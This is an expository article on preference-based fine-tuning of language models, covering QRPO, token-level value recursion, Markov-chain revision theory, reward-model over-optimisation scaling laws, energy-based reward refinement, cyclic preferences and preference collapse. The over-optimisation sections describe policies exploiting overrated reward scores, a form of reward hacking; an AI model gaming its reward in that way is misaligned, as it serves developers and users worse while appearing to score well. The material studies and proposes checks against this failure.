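$$u(x, y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x, y') \le r(x, y)\big].$$

If rewards vary continuously, a tenth of reference responses have quantiles below 0.1, half have quantiles below 0.5, and so on. The quantile is therefore uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, whatever the original rewards looked like. Since $Z$ is the average of $\exp(u/\beta)$ over reference responses,

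$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\, dt = \Big[\beta e^{t/\beta}\Big]_0^1 = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

This value is the same for every prompt. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 2,203, so $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77. The loss for one response is

$$\left(u(x, y) - \beta \log\left[\beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)\right] - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2.$$

A response at the 77th percentile should keep its reference probability. The best response should become ten times as likely, and the worst about 2,200 times less likely. In general, a response's target probability is at most about $1/\beta$ times its reference probability, a far tighter limit than an unbounded reward would set.

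The quantile is unknown, so QRPO generates a few reference responses and estimates it as the fraction that score no higher than the training response. With a single reference response, the estimate is always 0 or 1, but it is still correct on average, so regression on it has the same optimum as regression on the true quantile. An estimate of $\log Z$ lacks this advantage because it is biased.

Adding more reference responses steadily improved results when the training responses also came from the reference policy. When a stronger model wrote the training responses, one to three reference responses were enough, because most of the training responses scored higher than nearly everything the reference policy produced.

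Under the new reward, QRPO's optimal policy approximates generating $N = 1/\beta + 1$ responses and keeping the best. The match would be exact if the reward were $\log u$ instead of $u$, because the energy-based policy would then be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, u^{1/\beta}$, which is the distribution of the best of $N$ samples. With $u$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the average response is at the 90th percentile, compared with the 92nd for the best of 11. A policy that reached this optimum would nearly match the best of 11 while generating only one response.

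The quantile doesn't preserve how much better one response is than another. If all the reference responses to a prompt are almost equally good, their quantiles still range from 0 to 1, and the policy learns to separate them as strongly as it would separate excellent answers from terrible ones.

Rewards with few possible values also break the uniform distribution. Suppose half the reference responses are correct, with a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Correct responses then have a quantile of 1 and incorrect ones a quantile of 0.5, so at $\beta = 0.1$

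$$Z = \tfrac{1}{2} e^{10} + \tfrac{1}{2} e^{5} \approx 11{,}087,$$

which is five times the value from the formula. Matrenok and colleagues give a separate calculation for such cases, but it depends on how often each reward occurs, so $Z$ again needs an estimate for each prompt.

They compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, training 225 models with each method. All four used the same reward model, which DPO and SimPO need to turn into preferences. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model:

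| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | 23.0 | 9.8 | 25.3 | 13.4 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 |

QRPO is first or tied for first in every column, though its lead over SimPO is at most 2.8 points. Imitating the chosen responses made the model worse in three of the four settings. Matrenok and colleagues describe UltraFeedback's responses as lower in quality than the starting models' own. Most methods did best on that dataset when they trained on new responses from the starting model.

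They also checked the best model for each method and setting for length bias, and report that reward is less tied to length under QRPO and REBEL than under DPO and SimPO. For Llama trained with QRPO on UltraFeedback, however, the win rate was 65.6% before adjusting for length and 49.8% after, which suggests that its answers were long.

The advantage of a numerical reward should be clearest in programming, where the share of tests that a solution passes is a natural score. On LeetCode problems, QRPO raised the average pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, ahead of DPO at 30.2%, REBEL at 26.1% and SimPO at 22.3%. REBEL also uses the numerical scores but scored lower than DPO, so using them doesn't alone explain QRPO's lead over DPO.

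### What an autoregressive model can represent

Distillation and regression both assume that a model which chooses one token at a time can represent a distribution over whole responses. Blondel and colleagues prove that it can, in principle exactly. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with that token added. The reward can be split into token rewards $r(s, a)$, with everything on the last token if there is no natural way to divide it. At $\beta = 1$, with $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ counted as part of the reward, the matching logits are

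$$\ell(s, a) = r(s, a) + v(s'), \qquad v(s') = \log \sum_{a'} \exp \ell(s', a'),$$

where $v(s')$ is zero if $a$ ends the response. This soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning is a recursive form of the sum over continuations in Swamy and colleagues' argument. The value $v$ of the prompt, before any response token, is $\log Z(x)$.

Suppose responses A and B begin with "Yes" and C begins with "No". Their weights are 4, 2 and 1. The logit for "Yes" has to be $\ln(4 + 2) = \ln 6$ and the logit for "No" has to be 0, so the model starts with "Yes" six times in seven. It then continues with A two times in three, which gives A its correct probability of 4/7.

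Computing rewards from logits is easy, since $r(s, a) = \ell(s, a) - v(s')$ and all the positions in a response can be processed together. This is the implied token reward that Wulfmeier and colleagues used, but without their discount factor. Computing logits from rewards requires working back from the end of every possible response, which takes as long as computing $Z$.

The exact correspondence holds when the model can store a separate logit for every possible text up to a maximum length. A real network has far fewer parameters and shares them across all texts. The exact result shows that generating left to right does not by itself rule out any distributions, but not whether a particular network can learn the required sums from a practical amount of training. Blondel and colleagues also derive bounds on the error from distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one.

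### Theory of revision and of training with correctness rewards

Tan and Hong study a model that repeatedly revises its own answer, so its answers form a Markov chain. They assume that the reward for changing answer $f$ into answer $g$ is $h(g) - h(f)$, where $h$ measures quality. They also assume that the pretrained model is as likely to change $f$ into $g$ as $g$ into $f$, after correcting for how common each answer is in the data.

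If the instruction-tuned model is exactly the energy-based policy for this reward, its transition probabilities $T$ satisfy

$$\frac{T(g \mid f)}{T(f \mid g)} = \exp\big(V(f) - V(g)\big)$$

for some potential $V$. Their formula for $V$ drops a factor of two from the quality term, but the result survives the correction. It implies that repeated revision approaches a distribution proportional to $\exp(-V)$, provided that the chain can reach every answer and does not simply alternate between groups of them.

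An answer's potential depends on how common it is as well as how good it is, because $V$ also contains $-\log p_{\text{data}}$. A common answer can therefore have a lower potential than a better but unusual one. Tan and Hong also bound how many revisions it takes to reach a low-potential answer. If each revision lowers the potential by at least 0.5 on average, an answer 10 units above the minimum needs at most 20 revisions on average. They assume this steady improvement, so the bound doesn't show whether a given model improves its answers. They report no experiments of their own.

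For rewards of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, they get a more concrete result. They consider policies of the form $\pi_\lambda \propto \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(\lambda r)$, where $\lambda$ grows from 0 to $1/\beta$ during training. Such a policy changes how often the model is correct but leaves the relative frequencies of correct answers unchanged, and likewise for incorrect ones. The divergence between the target and the current policy then depends only on their accuracies, $R^*$ and $R$:

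$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) = R^* \log \frac{R^*}{R} + (1 - R^*) \log \frac{1 - R^*}{1 - R}.$$

If the reference policy is correct half the time and $\beta = 0.5$, the target accuracy is 88%. At $\lambda = 1$ the policy has reached 73% accuracy, and the remaining divergence is 0.067. The shortfall in the RLHF objective involves the reverse KL. The same argument gives its formula, with the two accuracies exchanged.

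Tan and Hong justify this path by assuming natural gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps in which each prompt's distribution changes independently. A network that shares parameters across prompts cannot follow the path exactly, because training it on one problem changes its answers to others. Training can also make one correct solution more common at the expense of another with the same reward.

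## Where the learned energy and the policy go wrong

The pairwise loss does not determine the reward of responses that were never compared, so the network extrapolates to them. The next stage of training then searches for the highest-scoring responses, including ones that the network overrates. Even if every score were accurate, a single number per response could not express some preferences, and the energy-based policy would still combine what people prefer with what the reference policy already tends to produce.

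### High scores that nobody checked

In an earlier example, a response with a reference probability of 0.001 and a weight of 10,000 received 91% of the probability under the energy-based policy. If the reward model gave it that weight by mistake, the policy would still produce that response about nine times out of ten. If the labelled pairs came from the reference policy, only about one pair in 500 for this prompt would contain the response, so labellers may never have judged it. Accuracy on held-out pairs would not reveal the error, because those pairs come from the same source and would also rarely contain the response.

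Ordinary random errors do less damage. Let the true rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and let the reward model add independent normal errors with variance $s^2$. If $K$ is the KL divergence of the energy-based policy from the reference policy, its average true reward rises by

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{1 + s^2}}.$$

With errors as large as the rewards, the policy still gets 71% of the gain that a perfect reward would give at the same $K$, and the gain never turns into a loss. True quality falls only if the highest scores are less reliable than this, so that further optimization replaces good responses with overrated ones.

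This happens in practice, and researchers call it over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold model labelled the data for smaller proxy models, then scored the policies trained against those proxies. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) recount in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that the gold reward first rose like $\sqrt{K}$ and then declined.

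The curve for reinforcement learning is $R(d) = d(a - b \log d)$, where $d = \sqrt{K}$ and $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. It peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. By this formula, a policy has lost its whole gain once its KL divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the value at the peak.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same curve to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's win rates as the measure of quality. The curve's error was half that of a quadratic in $K$, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well, so the results support the rise and fall in quality more than the exact formula. Correcting for response length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before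 training finishes its first pass through the data.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad and colleagues ask how the safe amount of optimisation grows with the number of comparisons, $M$. In their model, every response has an independent normal reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. Comparing two responses therefore gives no information about a third. However the policy uses the comparisons, its average gain over the reference policy is at most

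$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit in $K$ is the square-root law for a perfect reward. The limit in $M$ arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The best of $m$ normal draws lies roughly $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations above the mean. The expected reward of any response outside the comparisons is the mean, so moving probability there gains nothing.

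The divergence budget should therefore grow like $\log(pM)$, so each extra unit of KL requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Even if every response suited the prompt, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling only from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. Nobody knows $p$ for real data, so the rule gives the budget's growth rate but not its size. The rule also explains a plateau better than a decline, because unseen responses in this model are average rather than bad.

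To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each proxy they generated up to 8,192 responses per prompt, picked the one with the highest proxy score, and recorded the highest gold reward reached at any number of candidates. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, the predicted form, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A line in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to the predicted form for the statistical test to separate them. Results for the larger proxies favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noise-free. When simulated disagreement flipped a third of the labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies fell to about 95–96%.

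The experiment is good evidence for strongly diminishing returns, but less direct evidence for the counting argument. The datasets grew by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the experiment measured how well a reward model generalises to new prompts. The theory reduces this generalisation to the single number $p$.

### Energies over reward values

More comparisons and a stronger KL penalty both reduce over-optimisation. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, instead correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. Their energy applies to possible values of the reward, not to responses. Let $e$ be the embedding, the reward model's internal representation of a prompt and response. A small network $f(e, r)$ rates how plausible the value $r$ is for that embedding, and

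$$p(r \mid e) = \frac{\exp f(e, r)}{\int \exp f(e, r')\, dr'}.$$

The partition function here is an integral over one number. Training with an estimate of it was nevertheless unstable or gave worse results in early experiments, so they used ranking noise-contrastive estimation:

1. Score the preference data with the existing reward model. Drop the pairs in which the rejected response scores higher, about a quarter of the total.
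2. Add a little normal noise to a remaining score to get the positive example.
3. Draw 768 negatives from a wider normal distribution centred on the same score.
4. Train $f$ to pick out the positive, with Ma and Collins's correction for the proposal distribution.

To refine a new score, the method starts from the original value and runs up to 50 steps of gradient ascent on $f$. The value with the highest $f$ becomes the refined score. If the original value lies outside the range from −2 to 2, the search starts from a random number within that range.

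An exact fit would make this refinement pointless. The original score is a fixed linear function of $e$, so for any embedding the positives scatter around that score, and the fitted distribution would peak there. Improvements must come from the restricted starting range or from an inexact fit, perhaps because the small network smooths out scores that are inconsistent with those of similar responses.

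The same point applies to the width of the distribution. Lochab and Zhang report an average variance of 3.1 on a set of easy chat prompts and 1.2 on a harder set, and they interpret the wider spread as ambiguity in people's preferences. But an exact fit would give every response a variance of 1.2, the variance of the noise added in training. The extra width may only reflect a poor fit, since the training data contain one score per response and no record of how much people disagreed.

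The averages below are for two benchmarks of reward-model accuracy. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning:

| Reward model | RMB, original | RMB, refined | RewardBench, original | RewardBench, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 44 million parameters | 42.66 | 45.98 | 55.10 | 56.16 |
| Pythia, 1.3 billion | 38.77 | 41.12 | 58.18 | 59.13 |
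| Pythia, 2.6 billion | 40.13 | 42.63 | 57.02 | 58.22 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 66.69 | 66.86 | 93.14 | 93.43 |

The largest gain was 5.97 points, on harmlessness comparisons with the smallest model, which started at 52%, barely better than guessing. Refinement changed almost nothing for the only strong reward model in the table.

To test over-optimisation, Lochab and Zhang trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO for 3,000 steps against the 44-million-parameter reward model and scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With refined scores, gold reward peaked higher and declined later than with the original scores or ensembles of three reward models. It eventually declined under every method, and the advantage of refinement narrowed under a strong KL penalty. Refinement roughly doubled the time needed to score responses but was still faster than an ensemble. It looks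 useful for weak reward models, but the results do not establish that it delays over-optimisation with strong ones.

### Preferences that form a cycle

A single reward per response cannot represent preferences that form a cycle, so more accurate scores do not help. A group can have such preferences even if each member is consistent. If three annotators rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one.

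Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each response a vector in place of a single reward. In the simplest version the vector has two components, $(a, b)$, and the probability that response $i$ beats response $j$ is $\sigma(s_{ij})$ with

$$s_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the two responses changes the sign of $s_{ij}$, so the two probabilities add to one. If $b = 1$ for every response, then $s_{ij} = a_i - a_j$, which gives the Bradley-Terry model with $a$ as the reward.

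For vectors of equal length $\ell$, the score is $\ell^2$ times the sine of the angle from $i$ to $j$. Placing A, B and C at 0°, 120° and 240° reproduces the cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A by the same score, $0.866\,\ell^2$. Setting $\ell^2 = 0.80$ makes each score $\ln 2$ and each winner's probability two thirds, which matches the annotators' choices.

With more vector components, the model adds up several such terms, and Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough components it can express any set of pairwise probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Their network keeps the vectors at length 1 and learns to weight the terms according to the prompt. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 100 passes through the network, whereas a model that reads two responses together needs 4,950.

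Zhang and colleagues built four datasets with cyclic preferences by switching between the criteria in UltraFeedback, for example preferring one response for honesty and another for helpfulness. The vector model predicted 100% of the choices correctly, and the Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. A ranking of three responses can get at most two of a cycle's three comparisons right, so three of the four Bradley-Terry models were close to the ceiling of 67%, although Zhang and colleagues liken their results to random guessing. The test used new pairings of responses from the training set. It confirms that vectors can express cycles, but not that human preferences often contain them.

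On RewardBench, the best vector model built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma scored 82.29%, compared with 74.85% for Bradley-Terry. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 91.90% and 90.56%. Cyclic preferences can't explain these gains, since each test item is a single pair of responses. The extra components may instead make the model easier to fit.

To train a policy, Zhang and colleagues again give each response a single score, its average $s_{ij}$ against responses from the current policy, and fit the policy to these scores by regression. The scores therefore change as the policy changes. In the cycle, if the current policy always produces A, then C has the highest score, and once the policy has moved to C, B does. For this reason, they prove a guarantee for the average of the policies over many rounds, not for the last policy. Other methods look for the equilibrium of a game between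 two policies. In this cycle, the equilibrium policy produces each response a third of the time.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained with vector and Bradley-Terry reward models, using two sizes of each, two training methods and three rounds. Training with the vector model gave a higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all twelve comparisons, but a lower length-adjusted win rate in ten of them. In the most extreme case, answers averaged 3,249 tokens after training with the vector model and 1,969 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. Most of the vector model's apparent advantage in training therefore seems to come from longer answers.

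### How minority preferences disappear

The policy can also misrepresent what people prefer even when the reward is exactly right. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024, a different group from the one behind Direct Imitation Learning) trace this to the reference policy in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*.

Suppose someone asks for a drink suggestion, and 60% of people prefer the answer "coffee" to the answer "tea". A correct Bradley-Terry reward then gives coffee a reward $\ln 1.5$ higher. In the energy-based policy, the odds of coffee are the reference policy's odds multiplied by $1.5^{1/\beta}$:

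| Coffee under the reference policy | Coffee at $\beta = 1$ | Coffee at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.3% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 99.8% |

Only a reference policy that suggests coffee and tea equally often, with $\beta = 1$, reproduces the 60% share for coffee. If the reference policy usually suggests coffee, tea almost disappears from the output, although four in ten people prefer it, and if it usually suggests tea, the majority's choice almost disappears. Xiao, Li and colleagues use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which one option gets practically all the probability. Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence of the same family does not help, because the reference policy still multiplies the result. Stopping training early reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

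In measurements on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference policy usually gave one of two random responses to the same prompt nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the reason, since each additional token lowers a response's probability.

Their remedy, preference matching, changes the penalty so that the optimal policy is

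$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x, y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(r(x, y'))}.$$

To find the right penalty, add an unknown bonus $R(\pi_i)$ to each reward and maximise $\sum_i \pi_i (r_i + R(\pi_i))$. At the maximum, $r_i + R(\pi_i) + \pi_i R'(\pi_i)$ must have the same value for every response. Preference matching requires $r_i = \log \pi_i$ plus a constant, so

$$R(\pi) + \pi R'(\pi) = -\log \pi + \text{constant}.$$

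The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$. Integrating and dividing by $\pi$ gives $R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$, and the last two terms add only constants to the objective. The remaining bonus, $-\log \pi$, averaged over responses, is the policy's entropy. Preference matching is therefore RLHF at $\beta = 1$ with a uniform reference policy over all strings.

A uniform reference gives meaningless strings far too much weight, as in Hong and colleagues' infinite sum. Xiao, Li and colleagues trained an OPT model with a uniform reference, and it failed to write natural text. Its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. They therefore apply the entropy bonus only where the reference probability is at least $\alpha$, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere.

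A KL divergence measures how far each policy's relative probabilities for two responses were from the reward model's preferences. It fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 for Llama, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT. These results used a probability threshold $\alpha$ of 0.3 and 0.5. Hardly any complete response has a probability that high, so the threshold presumably applies to single tokens, and the proof for complete responses does not carry over directly. The entropy of the outputs also fell, although an entropy bonus should raise it.

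Removing the reference policy can also cause over-optimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) tested a closely related objective that also rewards entropy instead of closeness to the reference policy. A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model over-optimised severely, while models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily away from the reference policy without collapsing immediately. Models from well-tuned training with a KL penalty stayed close to it. The reference policy distorts preferences, but it also keeps the trained policy near responses that the reward model can score.

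A more basic objection is that people's choice frequencies are often the wrong target. If a fifth of annotators prefer a wrong answer to a factual question, a policy that matches their choices gives that answer a fifth of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues accept this and want matching only for questions of opinion. Even there, annotators may not represent the people who use the model, and one answer that mentions both coffee and tea may serve everyone better than a random choice between them.

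A policy that matches the target distribution over strings can also misrepresent how many people hold each opinion. Suppose there are 10 ways to word the coffee answer and 100 ways to word the tea answer, and each wording has the reward given above for its answer. The matching policy then suggests coffee only 13% of the time, although 60% of people prefer it in any single comparison.

### Checks for each failure

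*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. To detect over-optimisation, the judgements have to include responses from the trained policy. Developers can save the policy at several distances from the reference policy and have people compare each saved version's answers with the reference policy's. If the reward keeps rising while the human win rate falls, training has gone too far. Developers can also use these judgements to check whether the reward model is calibrated on new responses, meaning that responses it predicts will win 80% of the time do win that often. Rewards should be compared only between responses to the same prompt, because each prompt has an unknown reward offset. Developers using DPO also need to record the probability of the chosen responses,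 which can fall while the loss improves.

It makes sense to repeat the energy-based refinement search from several random starting points, at least for scores outside the usual range. In one example from Lochab and Zhang, the original reward model gave 10.59 to a speech claiming that one gender is superior and 7.10 to a refusal. Refinement changed these scores to 0.49 and 6.46. Under the method's rule, both searches started from random numbers, so one run can't establish that the correction is reliable. Capping the original scores at the limits of the usual range would be a baseline that takes little compute.

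To look for cycles, labellers can compare all three pairs among three responses to a prompt. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of such triples. Labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly would also produce cycles, 18% of the time if the rewards are $\ln 4$, $\ln 2$ and 0 and each pair is labelled once. Cycles are therefore evidence against a scalar reward only if they occur more often than the fitted model predicts, and collecting several labels per pair makes that excess easier to detect.

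To check for preference collapse, a developer can sample a few hundred answers to each of several opinion questions from both the reference policy and the trained one, and sort them by the opinion expressed. The developer can then compare each opinion's share of the answers with a survey of the people whose preferences matter. If the trained policy exaggerates a majority view even where the reference policy was evenly split, the temperature $\beta$ is probably too low. If the trained policy's errors follow the reference policy's leanings, raising $\beta$ would make them worse, and the reference policy needs more balanced training data.
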